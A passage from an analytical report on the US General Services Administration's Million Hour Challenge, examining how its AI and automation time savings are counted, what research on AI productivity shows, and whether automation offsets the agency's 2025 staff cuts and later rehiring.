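| Officers still do one check in five by hand | −800 |
| Officers spend five minutes on each of the other 6,400, sending the request and reading the result | −533 |
| Developers fix the bot when a database changes | −100 |
| The team builds the bot (first year only) | −160 |
| Net saving in the first year | 2,407 |

The bot would still be well worth building, but it would save only 60% of the hours originally projected. Low use reduces the savings most. With an AI chatbot, checking could easily reduce them more, because someone has to read every answer.

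The playbook recommends comparing results with projections later. It also warns agencies not to measure so much that they forget the burden of collecting the data, a fair concern for a short-staffed agency.

*The Blueprint Beneath the Bots*, a review by the training firm Zachman International & FEAC Institute, lists the playbook's measures as "capacity identified", "capacity created" and a "realization rate". The names suggest that the rate is the share of identified hours that an agency frees. GSA does not appear to have published this rate for the Million Hour Challenge. Its figures from 2019 imply a rate of around 30%.

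According to Zachman International & FEAC Institute, the playbook also values each hour at a flat $70, which would make a million hours worth $70 million. That is an estimate of the time's value, and GSA's spending falls only if it pays fewer employees or contractors, or avoids hiring people it would otherwise need. The firm likes the playbook but advises executives to read the hours with "healthy skepticism" and to judge the programme by results such as faster certification of funds and clean audits. The advice is sensible, although those results depend on many things besides automation.

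#### New work

A count of the hours that GSA removes is a gross figure. It does not subtract the new work that the agency gives employees, so it does not show whether they have more time.

Staff at TTS must now report by 6 p.m. each day what they accomplished, what they will work on next and what is holding them up, according to *GSA brings back daily work reports, with threat of disciplinary action* (Robles, 2026). Sam Corcos, who leads TTS, sent the order to more than 200 employees, and it took effect on November 9, 2026, according to Raw Story's *DOGE holdover threatens 'adverse action' against federal workers in email order* (2026), which relays a report by the Washington Sun.

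If each report takes ten minutes, 200 employees each spend 50 minutes a week writing them. That is about 8,700 hours a year under the playbook's formula, not counting time spent reading the reports. This is less than 1% of the million-hour goal but more than twice the projected saving from the contractor-check bot.

The reports might also save time. Corcos wrote that they would help leaders see progress and find "blockers", and he assigned an engineer to sort through the problems that employees raise. If that engineer quickly solves a problem that has held up a whole team, the reports could be worth the trouble. Some employees doubt it, and one told the Sun that the rule reflected a "basic distrust" of federal workers. A gross count of hours would leave out both the time spent on the reports and any time they save.

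The work that employees inherit from departed colleagues is a much bigger omission. If automation spares an employee two hours of data entry a week, but the employee takes on five hours of a former colleague's duties, GSA can truthfully count two hours saved even though the employee has three more hours of work than before.

### Does a yearly saving count once or every year?

The playbook's terms suggest that GSA counts a full year's saving once for each project. The formula gives "annualized hours", and one sample goal for agencies is "annualized capacity created or redeployed". The "or" means an agency could meet that goal by freeing time without showing what employees did with it, although the Million Hour Challenge promises to shift the time to more valuable work.

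GSA counts a year's saving once for each project, even if the project runs for more or less than a year before the challenge ends on September 30, 2027. If a project starts after October 1, 2026, GSA counts more hours than the project saves by the end of the challenge, and if it starts earlier, GSA counts fewer. Suppose the agency launched the contractor-check bot on January 1, 2026, and it worked as projected. It would have saved employees 7,000 hours by the end of the challenge, but GSA would count 4,000.

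Counting the full annual figure in each fiscal year would overstate the savings more. A bot launched on August 1, 2026, would be credited with 4,000 hours for FY2026 and another 4,000 for FY2027, even though it would have saved employees only about 4,700 hours by the deadline. There is no sign that GSA counts this way, but its published wording does not rule it out.

GSA also hasn't made clear whether it counts savings from bots that were already running when the challenge began. Those savings could make up more than half of the million hours.

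### The progress figures

The claims that GSA officials have made so far do not form a consistent series.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Stephen Ehikian | Over 300,000 hours "saved" | Automation of back-office work in the first half of 2025 |
| April 14, 2026 | Michael Lynch | About 400,000 hours "identified" | Ways to remove low-value work |
| June 3, 2026 | Michael Lynch | More than halfway to the goal | Not specified |
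| Later in June 2026 | Michael Lynch | About 400,000 hours | Automation that GSA had been able to "unlock with technology" |
| Later in June 2026 | Michael Lynch | 500,000 hours | Employees' suggestions for work to eliminate or optimize |

Ehikian, who was then running GSA, made his claim before the challenge period began. Government Executive (2025) also quoted him as saying that, on average, about half of GSA's employees used the GSAi chatbot each day. If that is right, much of the rise in AI use that Lynch described in June 2026, and some of the time savings that came with it, had already happened by July 2025. It is unclear whether the 2026 figures include any of Ehikian's 300,000 hours.

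Lynch's wording became stronger between April and June. In April he described hours that GSA had only identified. In June he spoke of automation that GSA had already been able to "unlock", and Nextgov wrote that the agency had "documented" the other 500,000 hours. "Documented" could mean that GSA measured the savings after the change, or just that it recorded employees' estimates.

In April, 400,000 hours seemed to be the total, but in June the same number covered only automation. If the two sets of figures are comparable, GSA took 28 weeks to find the first 400,000 hours and then added 500,000 in at most 11 weeks, more than three times as fast.

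It seems more likely that Lynch's April figure covered only automation and that he added a separate count of staff suggestions in June. If so, the automation figure did not grow between April and June, but Lynch went from describing the hours as "identified" to describing them as something GSA had achieved. Either the agency put almost everything it had identified into use within about two months, or Lynch was describing much the same hours more confidently.

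His June statement does not settle the matter. Washington Technology reported on June 3 that GSA was "more than halfway" to its goal, which would be an odd way to describe 900,000 hours out of a million. He may have given the interview some time before it was published, or estimated cautiously.

The 900,000 total in FEDmanager's headline is also correct only if the two June figures don't overlap. If an employee suggested simplifying a report and then used AI to write the shorter version, GSA could record the saving as a staff suggestion, as automation, or as both.

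David Shive also said at the June event that "we're 50% of the way there" and that he expected to reach 90% within a year. He was discussing how AI could improve government services and equip federal employees, so his percentages don't measure progress toward the million hours.

Lynch's June figures are the latest readily available. He has since left GSA, and in October the agency reported the number of completed projects rather than hours.

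GSA could be close to finished or far behind, depending on what the 900,000 hours are. If they are yearly savings that were fully in effect by July 1, 2026, employees would get back about 1.1 million hours by the end of September 2027. GSA would exceed a two-year total of one million without starting another project, but would be 100,000 short of saving a million hours a year. If GSA has only identified the 900,000 hours and frees 30% of them, the share its 2019 figures suggest it freed then, employees would get back about 340,000 hours over the same 15 months. The actual result is probably between these two, since Lynch described at least some of the savings as already achieved.

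### What a million hours amounts to

The government counts a full-time work-year as 2,087 paid hours when it converts annual salaries into hourly pay. By that measure, a million hours is about 479 work-years. Spread over the two years of the challenge, it equals the work of about 240 full-time employees. If GSA instead means to reach a rate of a million hours a year, that equals the work of about 479 full-time employees for as long as the changes last.

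Paid hours include holidays and leave. An employee with 20 days of annual leave works about 1,840 hours a year, and dividing by that number would raise the 479 to about 544. But 2,087 is the better divisor for estimates from the playbook's formula, which also ignores time off by assuming 52 weeks at 40 hours, or 2,080 hours a year. The two simplifications roughly cancel out.

PBS had lost roughly 2,600 people by November 2025, who accounted for about 5.4 million paid hours a year. The whole agency lost more. For illustration, the last row of this table assumes that 5,000 people left, which would be 40% of a workforce of 12,500.

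| | One million hours in total over two years | One million hours every year |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours a year | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Full-time jobs | About 240 | About 479 |
| Share of the hours PBS lost | 9% | 18% |
| Share of the hours GSA lost, if 5,000 people left | 5% | 10% |

Even if GSA meets the more ambitious version of the goal, it will make up for only about a tenth of the time it lost. Comparing the savings with PBS alone overstates their effect, because they come from every part of the agency. Hiring could restore more staff time. Robles reported in November that FAS aims to hire 1,000 people, who would add more than two million paid hours a year, more than double what GSA would save by automating a million hours a year.

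The goal looks more achievable when the hours are divided among the remaining employees. If there are about 7,500, saving 500,000 hours a year means saving each one about 1.3 hours of routine work a week. Saving a million hours a year would require about 2.6 hours a week each.

Lynch's figure for automation is also modest per person. If 70% of those 7,500 employees regularly use AI, and their use accounts for all 400,000 hours over a year, each saves an average of about an hour and a half a week.

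## What do studies of other workplaces find about time saved with AI?

Office workers who use AI usually say it saves them time, typically one to two hours a week. Researchers who measure finished work tend to find much smaller savings, or none. Programmers are the main exception. They clearly produce more code with AI, though the increase in released programs is smaller.

Results depend heavily on what researchers measure. Suppose a chatbot takes ten minutes to draft a report that used to take an employee an hour. The employee may say it saved 50 minutes. Someone timing the whole task might find that it saved 30 minutes, because the employee spent 20 minutes correcting the draft. If the report then waits a week for a manager's approval, as it always has, the customer gets it at almost the same time as before. GSA's million-hour figures appear to be based largely on estimates like the employee's.

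### The British government's Copilot trials

The largest government trial took place in the UK from September 30 to December 31, 2024. About 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

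That average comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They chose a band for the time they saved, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and the analysts used the middle of each band. Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group. People who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it, and 82% of the respondents did not want to go back to working without Copilot. The Government Digital Service advised readers to consult other research on what such figures mean in practice.

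Usage logs from the Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, show that its licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or just over one a day (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, they would have had to save about 23 minutes with each action. The people who answered the larger survey were probably heavier users, since 39% of them said they used Copilot several times a day. Their estimates could be fairly accurate for themselves and still be far too high for the average licence holder.

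The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, also took part in the larger trial but did its own evaluation with a comparison group. DWP (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 employees without a licence, and asked how long they spent on eight routine tasks. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

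This is a better design, but it isn't clear that its estimate of 19 minutes is more accurate than the 10 to 12 minutes DWP found before adjusting for interest in AI. DWP argues that people keen on AI may spend longer on some tasks anyway, so the unadjusted estimate would hide part of the benefit. But it asked about that interest after people had used Copilot, and a good experience with the tool could have increased it.

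The 19 minutes also looks like an average per task rather than a daily total. DWP's separate estimates for the eight tasks run from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information, and average 19. Someone who did all eight would save 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour. Some of the difference between the groups probably has nothing to do with Copilot. DWP gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and had no measurements from before the trial.

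### What happened when a department checked the estimates

The Department for Business and Trade gave around 70% of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked them to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording how long each task took with Copilot and guessing how long it would have taken without it. The analysts used 300 diaries, which covered about 1,400 tasks.

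The analysts then made two corrections that the larger trial had not. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the employee did not use what Copilot produced, or had done the task only because Copilot was available. The average saving per task fell from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 1.7 hours to 0.4 for editing documents, but only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting.

The second correction may be too harsh, because a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up could be useful even though it takes time. But it is extra work, so an agency that counts hours removed from its workload shouldn't count it as a saving.

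The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know which people had used Copilot scored the results. This table compares those sessions with the diaries. The diary figures are approximate because the department rounded them to a tenth of an hour.

| Task | Minutes saved, by diary | After both corrections | Minutes saved when timed | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
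|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports or research | 96 | 48 | 29 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 | 12 | Under 1 | 4.3 and 4 |
| Analysing data | 120 | 36 | −4 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Making slides | 48 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 and 5 |

The timed sessions had so few people that one slow typist could change a result, and the set tasks were shorter than much of the work in the diaries. Still, the sessions support the diaries on summaries, where Copilot users were much faster and also more accurate. Diary keepers reported large savings on data analysis, but the Copilot users whom the department watched were slower and made more mistakes. They finished slides sooner but did much worse work, which would still count as a success if only minutes saved were measured.

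The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Colleagues without Copilot did not notice any improvement in the people who had it. Measuring productivity was not the department's main aim, and it collected little data on the question, so it could easily have missed a real but modest gain.

### Where the saved time goes

Most people say they spend the time they save on other work. In the DWP survey, 89% of the users who answered this question said this, and some interviewees mentioned project work or planning that they would otherwise have put off.

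In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard got a similar answer from a much larger group in Denmark and could check some of its consequences in official records. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including office clerks, accountants and lawyers. About 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other tasks.

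The researchers then linked the answers to monthly records of pay and working hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after its launch, they found no difference in earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not changed their staffing or wage bills either. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

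Neither pay nor hours measures output. If an office clerk handles more letters in the same hours for the same salary, these records don't show the increase. The Danish results are therefore good evidence that chatbots had not yet reduced the amount of labour employers needed, but weak evidence of whether employees got more done.

Part of the time saved may go to work that AI creates. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the tools even where employers did nothing to promote them, and around 17% had where employers did. The new tasks included checking AI's output and writing rules for its use. An estimate of time saved on the original task would not include the time spent on these new ones.

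Suh and Oh, economists at South Korea's central bank, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported little or no change.

Users also estimated their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. If people turned saved time into extra work, those who saved the most time should report the largest increases. The correlation between time saved and increased output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers kept much of the saved time as slack during the working day. That doesn't shorten queues, though it may be good for the workers, who tended to report more job satisfaction if they saved more time.

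The Korean figures are self-reported too, and people are probably even worse at estimating their output than their time. Random errors in both answers would push the correlation toward zero, so the survey doesn't show that saved time never leads to more output, but it gives no support for assuming that it does.

Public employees in the United States and other countries also tend to describe gains that change their jobs only modestly. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 of them in March 2025, including 950 Americans, for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* Of those who used AI, 79% said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said their employers now expected more of them. If managers had noticed large gains, more would probably have raised their expectations. The respondents came from an online panel whose members may be unusually comfortable with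 technology, and only 19% of the Americans worked for the federal government.

In an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers, AI made people more productive but did not reduce their workload. The researchers warned of pressure and burnout (Axios, *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds*, 2026).

Field experiments, which compare workers who have a tool with others who don't, depend less on enthusiasm. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) summarizes a six-month experiment across 66 firms, in which access to generative AI saved office workers about two hours a week on email. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment, possibly the same one, that found time savings but no detectable change in the mix of tasks people did. This matters for GSA because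 it promises to move hours from low-value to high-value work, and employees can instead spend the time they save on more of the same work.

### Programmers produce more, but less of it gets released

Software companies keep detailed records of their programmers' output, so researchers who study them don't have to rely on estimates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company would measure output by counting pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to a program. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

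The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose only about 12% when someone first used AI, and most of the gain came later as people used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave much smaller estimates.

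A public target gives people a reason to raise the measured number without improving their work. Developers could, for example, have split each change into two. The researchers checked for this and found that the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The researchers could not tell how useful the extra code was.

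As output doubled, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while AI tools took over much of the checking. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Measuring output alone would have missed these effects on review. Monthly spending on the main AI tool also rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

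This setting was close to ideal because the company put no limit on AI use and much of its code was recent. The gain was 44% in newer code but only about 12% in older code, which was too small to distinguish from chance. An agency with many old systems would probably see results closer to 12%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked code through to its release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. More new apps also reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

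The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair because the higher figure includes agents that work on their own. The researchers did not estimate those agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software. Without them, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than releases. The researchers attribute the gap to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes, testing and deciding what users want, where work can pile up as coding gets faster.

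### How much of this applies to GSA?

The British trials are the closest match for GSA's chatbots because civil servants there used AI for similar work, such as drafting, summarizing and searching. GSA can reasonably expect to save time on summaries and first drafts. It should be more skeptical of claims of large savings on email, and of any estimate that leaves out the time spent checking the AI's output.

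Those trials are old by AI standards, however. The British civil servants used the late 2024 and early 2025 versions of Copilot, the Danish records end in December 2024, and the Korean survey dates from mid-2025. The software company's developers had much newer tools, up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GSA's staff now have better models than the British did, so the poor results on spreadsheets and slides may no longer hold. Better models will do less to shorten approvals that take a week or to change how people use a spare ten minutes.

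The 400,000 hours that Lynch credited to automation are in line with what workers elsewhere report. If about 5,250 GSA employees use AI regularly, they would save roughly 370,000 hours a year at the Korean rate and 520,000 at the British one, assuming 46 working weeks of 40 hours. His figure is therefore believable as an estimate of time saved, but it has the same weaknesses as the surveys and does not show how much extra work GSA gets done.

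None of these studies tests rule-based bots. Such bots need less checking than chatbots, so less of the time they save should be lost to it. But the programmers' experience with reviewers still applies. For example, a contracting officer has to sign the contract changes that GSA's CLARA bot drafts. If bots prepare more files than the remaining officers can read, the files will wait, or the officers will approve them with less care.

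The studies offer even less evidence about work that GSA stops doing, which accounts for much of the total. Employees have no AI output to check in these cases, but how they will use the time is as uncertain as when a chatbot saves it. GSA's staff may spend more of it working than the Koreans did, because many have taken over the duties of colleagues who left and have a backlog.

GSA could count finished work to see whether the saved hours are leading to more of it. For example, some contractors faced waits of up to five months in 2025. If the saved hours are reaching contracting staff, those waits should be getting shorter, unless the workload has grown just as fast. GSA does not appear to have published figures that show whether the waits are getting shorter.

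## Is automation replacing the staff who left?

Automation is replacing the staff who left only to a small extent. GSA's software mostly handles data entry, lookups and reports, while much of the work that suffered after the cuts consists of running buildings, overseeing construction and negotiating leases. GSA is now trying to hire people for those jobs. It planned about 400 hires at PBS in the spring of 2026 and 1,000 at FAS in November. If it fills all 1,400 posts, the new staff will be paid for about 2.9 million hours a year, nearly three times what the Million Hour Challenge would save even if it reached a million hours every year.

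### What "replace" can mean

Lynch said in April that the aim was to "not replace people" and that the saved hours would help with GSA's "workforce challenges". Both statements can be true, because people use "replace" for several different decisions. GSA could dismiss a clerk because a bot now does the job, wait for the clerk to retire and leave the post empty, or use the bot to cover for a clerk who left a year ago.

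There is no sign that GSA has dismissed anyone to replace them with software. Most of the people who left in 2025 went before the challenge's two-year period began, and PBS offered deferred resignation to all its employees, whether or not a bot could do their work. But Lynch's assurance does not cover empty posts, and GSA is more open about shrinking the workforce in its advice to other agencies. Its EOA playbook refers to a "clear mandate for agencies to deliver efficiencies and reduce workforces". The playbook's sample goals include targets for cutting employees and contractors, as well as for better customer service and higher job satisfaction.

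An agency can choose among those goals, so the list does not prove that GSA set a target for job cuts. But the finance office shrank while using the method, by eliminating vacant posts during its hiring freeze.

FAS comes closest to having an official plan to cover for missing staff with software. It told the inspector general that it would use automation and AI to make up for its lack of staff. GSA (2026) later reorganized FAS into five portfolios and said the change supported the president's orders on "Workforce Optimization and Procurement Consolidation". It also created an office called Transform to speed up automation and introduce AI.

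Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, told Government Executive in August 2025 that the civil service "needs to evolve, but it cannot be replaced by AI." He was talking about the government as a whole, and he also wanted agencies to build up their employees' technical skills so they could make full use of AI. His position is close to what Lynch says he wants. They would probably disagree more about whether GSA still has enough people to do it.

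### What employees and senators say

The PBS employees who spoke to Government Executive in August 2026 mostly wanted more staff. One said that PBS had lost nearly half its workforce "but retained 100% of the work". Another said "we don't have enough people" and that managers had realised they had let too many people go. A third described a "brain drain effect that will take a decade to recover from".

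The reporter spoke to only a handful of people, most of them anonymous and all from PBS, and the article does not give their views on automation, so we can't tell from it whether bots have made anyone's work easier. But their accounts agree with GAO's finding that PBS cut staff without planning its workforce, and they describe a loss of knowledge that a count of hours does not measure. An experienced leasing specialist knows which landlords will negotiate and which buildings have a history of leaks, and much of that knowledge was never in a database that a bot or a chatbot could search.

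Some of the staff who left may not come back. A former Public Buildings Service employee who received a layoff notice called the new hiring "bittersweet" and said he would never return to federal employment under this administration. NOTUS interviewed a former employee at another agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, which had lost two-thirds of its staff. The agency invited her to interview for a job in March 2026, and she didn't take it.

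The clearest complaint in Congress has been about maintenance. Republican Senators Kevin Cramer and John Boozman and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin are sponsoring the bill to let the courts manage some of their own buildings. Cramer said courthouses were too often "at the bottom of the priority list for maintenance, repairs, and upgrades". Better office software at GSA would satisfy the senators only if it led to faster repairs.

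### Which of the lost work can software do?

GSA gives employees five questions for spotting work to automate: whether the process is structured clearly enough to explain to a new employee, involves several applications, follows well-established rules, is prone to human error, and has a high, steady volume. Examples in the playbook include data entry, standard reports, compliance checks, routine messages to customers and tracking whether tasks are complete.

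PBS is hiring for rather different work. GlobeSt reports that PBS chief of staff Donna Dix named facilities management, acquisition and project management as the areas of greatest need. In August, PBS advertised for building managers, construction managers and lease contracting officers. Each of these jobs includes some tasks that suit software and many that don't. The table below roughly divides these tasks, based on GSA's questions and the tools it already has.

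| Job | Tasks that suit software | Tasks that still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Building manager | Log repair requests, schedule inspections, report energy use | Inspect a leak, deal with an unhappy tenant, decide which repair comes first |
| Construction manager | Track deadlines, collect review comments, compare invoices with the contract | Visit the site, judge the quality of the work, settle disputes with the contractor |
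| Lease contracting officer | Find terms in old leases, look up a bidder's record, prepare routine changes | Negotiate the rent, weigh competing offers, sign the lease |

The middle column could grow. A current AI model can write a useful first comparison of two landlords' offers, which a rule-based bot can't do, and an agent might also collect the missing documents. The officer would still be responsible for the decision and would have to check the comparison before relying on it. Site visits and repairs will be harder to automate, which matters because Administrator Ed Forst told senators in May that half of GSA's buildings were in "fair" or "poor" condition.

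PBS kept about 55% of its staff. If its workload stayed the same, software would have to remove 45% of the working time from the average job to make up for the cuts. Suppose instead that half of each job suits software, and that software saves 40% of the time spent on that half. That would save 20% of the total time, so the remaining staff could do about 69% of the old workload. This is much better than 55%, but almost a third of the work would still be undone or late.

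The gap is wider in the region where each remaining leasing employee had about three times as much work. Automating the paperwork would help, but it would not let employees negotiate leases three times as fast.

PBS may now have more than "100% of the work", because it has taken on new projects since the cuts. The administration plans to sell the headquarters of the Agriculture Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and to move the Education Department's staff into leased space. GSA is also preparing to renovate its own headquarters by December 2028. GlobeSt, citing WIRED, reports that PBS is helping Immigration and Customs Enforcement lease offices around the country. These projects are poorly suited to automation because each is a one-off with many parties to consult.

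Other delays come mostly from the approval process, which neither automation nor more staff would shorten much. Forst told a House committee in March that projects above $3.9 million need several approvals before GSA can get the money. By his figures, approval takes an average of 436 days for major repairs, 325 for new construction and 244 for leases.

Automation is better suited to purchasing, where much of the work is repetitive and done on a screen. HACMAN, for example, handled the typing for thousands of orders, while an employee still made each purchase. But GSA has lost many of the people who would make those purchases. Jeff Koses, a senior GSA purchasing official, said the agency's acquisition workforce fell by 30% in 2025, FedScoop reported. The agency lost both longtime leaders and entry-level staff, and Koses suggested that the loss of junior employees could be the bigger worry.

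That loss will be hard to fix with software. Junior staff have traditionally done many of the lookups and routine checks that GSA wants to automate, and they learn the job partly by doing them. If a bot does all the searches on a company's record, a trainee needs another way to learn what a bad record looks like. GSA can teach this only if it has enough experienced people with time to do so.

### GSA's return to hiring

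GSA began to reverse some of its cuts in the autumn of 2025, when it offered laid-off Public Buildings Service employees their jobs back. Its plans for 2026 go beyond rehiring those employees.

| Date | Part of GSA | Plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30, 2026 | PBS | About 400 hires over six months | The Jackpot |
| Spring 2026 | FAS | 54 recent graduates for a training programme | The Jackpot |
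| August 2026 | PBS | 142 vacancies advertised | Government Executive |
| November 2026 | FAS | 1,000 hires, with an emphasis on entry-level staff | Robles |

These numbers describe planned and advertised jobs, and GSA does not appear to have published how many people have started work. An agency official told Government Executive in August that GSA had "a few hundred approved hiring opportunities" and had already filled many positions. That total included internal promotions, which fill one job but vacate another, so they don't increase the number of employees. The 142 vacancies probably overlap with the 400 hires planned in March, so adding them would count some jobs twice.

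New hires also have to outnumber the people who leave. Across the major agencies, about 66,000 people joined in the first half of 2025, but 134,000 left, according to GAO. Turnover at PBS is surely lower now, but if 6% of its roughly 3,100 employees leave in a year, it needs about 190 recruits, nearly half of the 400 it planned to hire, just to stay the same size.

#### PBS is refilling jobs

One employee described the PBS hiring as "replacements for all the firings". The official who spoke to Government Executive said GSA was investing "to meet its evolving mission needs", and the notice to PBS staff referred to "continued growth". The employee's description fits better, because PBS is recruiting for leasing, construction and building management, where it lost many people. Even with 400 more employees, it would have about 3,500, compared with almost 5,700 in September 2024.

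The 400 new hires would work about 835,000 paid hours a year, a little over 15% of the hours PBS lost. They would need training and may take months to become as useful as the people who left.

#### FAS is also growing

The FAS plan is harder to classify because the service's duties are expanding. According to Washington Technology's *GSA to ‘quadruple' in size to centralize procurement across the government* (2025), the head of FAS told employees in March 2025 that GSA would manage about $400 billion in purchasing, which would mean several times as much work. That same month, GSA offered to pay staff to resign.

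The new duties look likely to last. In June 2026 the acting head of FAS argued that centralized purchasing was the job GSA was created to do (Wakeman, 2026, *GSA’s centralization push is a return to its roots*). The idea goes back to the Hoover Commission, which proposed federal government reforms in the late 1940s. According to GSA's *FY26-27 Agency Priority Goal (APG) Statements*, the consolidation due by September 30, 2027 should make purchasing faster.

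Jennifer Hill, the new head of FAS, is a former banking executive (Will, 2026, *GSA appoints former banking exec as new government contracting head*). About two weeks after Hill's appointment, Robles reported that Hill planned to hire 1,000 people. Her other priorities were to consolidate purchasing and attract more customers, so she seems to want many of the recruits for new work. FAS lost more than 300 contracting staff in 2025. Replacing only those people would leave around 700 posts for growth, but FAS also lost employees in other roles, so the number is probably smaller.

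FAS had a tight schedule, with a little over ten months from the announcement to recruit people, train them and finish the consolidation. Entry-level staff are easier to find than experienced contracting officers, and hiring them addresses the shortage Koses described, but they will need close supervision in their first year. FAS may also recruit from the agencies whose purchasing it takes over, which would help FAS but add no staff to the government as a whole.

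If FAS does several times as much buying, even 1,000 more people may not be enough without better software. Automation there would mainly reduce the number of people GSA has to hire, and would do less to replace the staff who left.

#### Why does the budget show a cut?

GSA's budget request to Congress seems to contradict this hiring. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification* plans for just under 9,000 full-time employees, nearly 1,000 fewer than current levels, according to a Federal News Network story reposted by The Jackpot. To hire 1,400 people and still shrink by nearly 1,000, GSA would have to lose about 2,400 others.

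However, a cut of nearly 1,000 to just under 9,000 means that GSA had almost 10,000 employees in the spring of 2026. If those were the people left after a loss of nearly 40%, GSA would have had more than 16,000 in October 2024, far more than the roughly 12,500 used in the estimates of lost hours. The budget figure may include funded jobs that were vacant.

If so, the contradiction mostly disappears. An agency that had fallen from 12,500 employees to about 7,500 could hire nearly 1,500 people and stay within a limit of 9,000. It would report a cut in budgeted jobs while its actual staff grew.

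Even then, GSA would have about 3,500 fewer employees than before the cuts, a loss of about 7.3 million paid hours a year. Even saving a million hours every year would make up only about 14% of that loss. GSA would have to cover the rest by dropping services, giving up buildings or asking more of its staff. These estimates use rounded figures, but a more accurate headcount probably wouldn't change the conclusion because the gap is so large.

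GSA's budget plan also differs from the government-wide one. Bloomberg Law's *A Year After DOGE, Trump Administration Is Quietly Hiring Again* reported in April 2026 that the president's budget would allow a small increase in total federal employment in 2027. Job announcements on the government's main hiring site had risen 23% from February to March. GSA's hiring is therefore part of a wider shift, and the Million Hour Challenge probably did little to cause or prevent it.

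### Other agencies that cut staff

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a smaller share of its staff than GSA. In July 2025, the EPA announced that its workforce had fallen about 23% since January, from 16,155 to 12,448, and that it would close its Office of Research and Development. Chatbots can help the remaining scientists search and summarize studies, but they can't collect water samples or run a laboratory. As at PBS, how well automation can replace the staff who left depends as much on the work they did as on how many of them left.

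The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, should be easier to automate because much of its work is processing forms and answering similar questions. By June 2025 it had lost about a quarter of its staff, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the agency. The IRS soon reversed some of the cuts. Axios' *Agencies scramble to rehire federal workers after DOGE layoffs* (2025) reported that the agency let go of thousands of recently hired or promoted employees in February. On May 19 it told managers that these workers would be back that Friday, many without a laptop or a desk.

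The IRS was using AI in 126 ways by the summer of 2025, according to a GAO count reported in FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). Voice bots answered taxpayers' routine questions, machine-learning models helped choose which returns to audit, and other tools rewrote old computer code. The count does not measure how much work these tools took over or whether taxpayers got better answers. GAO also found that the staff cuts had removed 63 IRS employees who worked on AI, which weakened the agency's ability to build and introduce more of these tools.

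GSA made a similar mistake when it closed 18F. The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, is now trying to rebuild its technical staff. Bracken (2026) reported in November that the department's Common Services Center was recruiting IT professionals while promoting AI across the division (*After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*).
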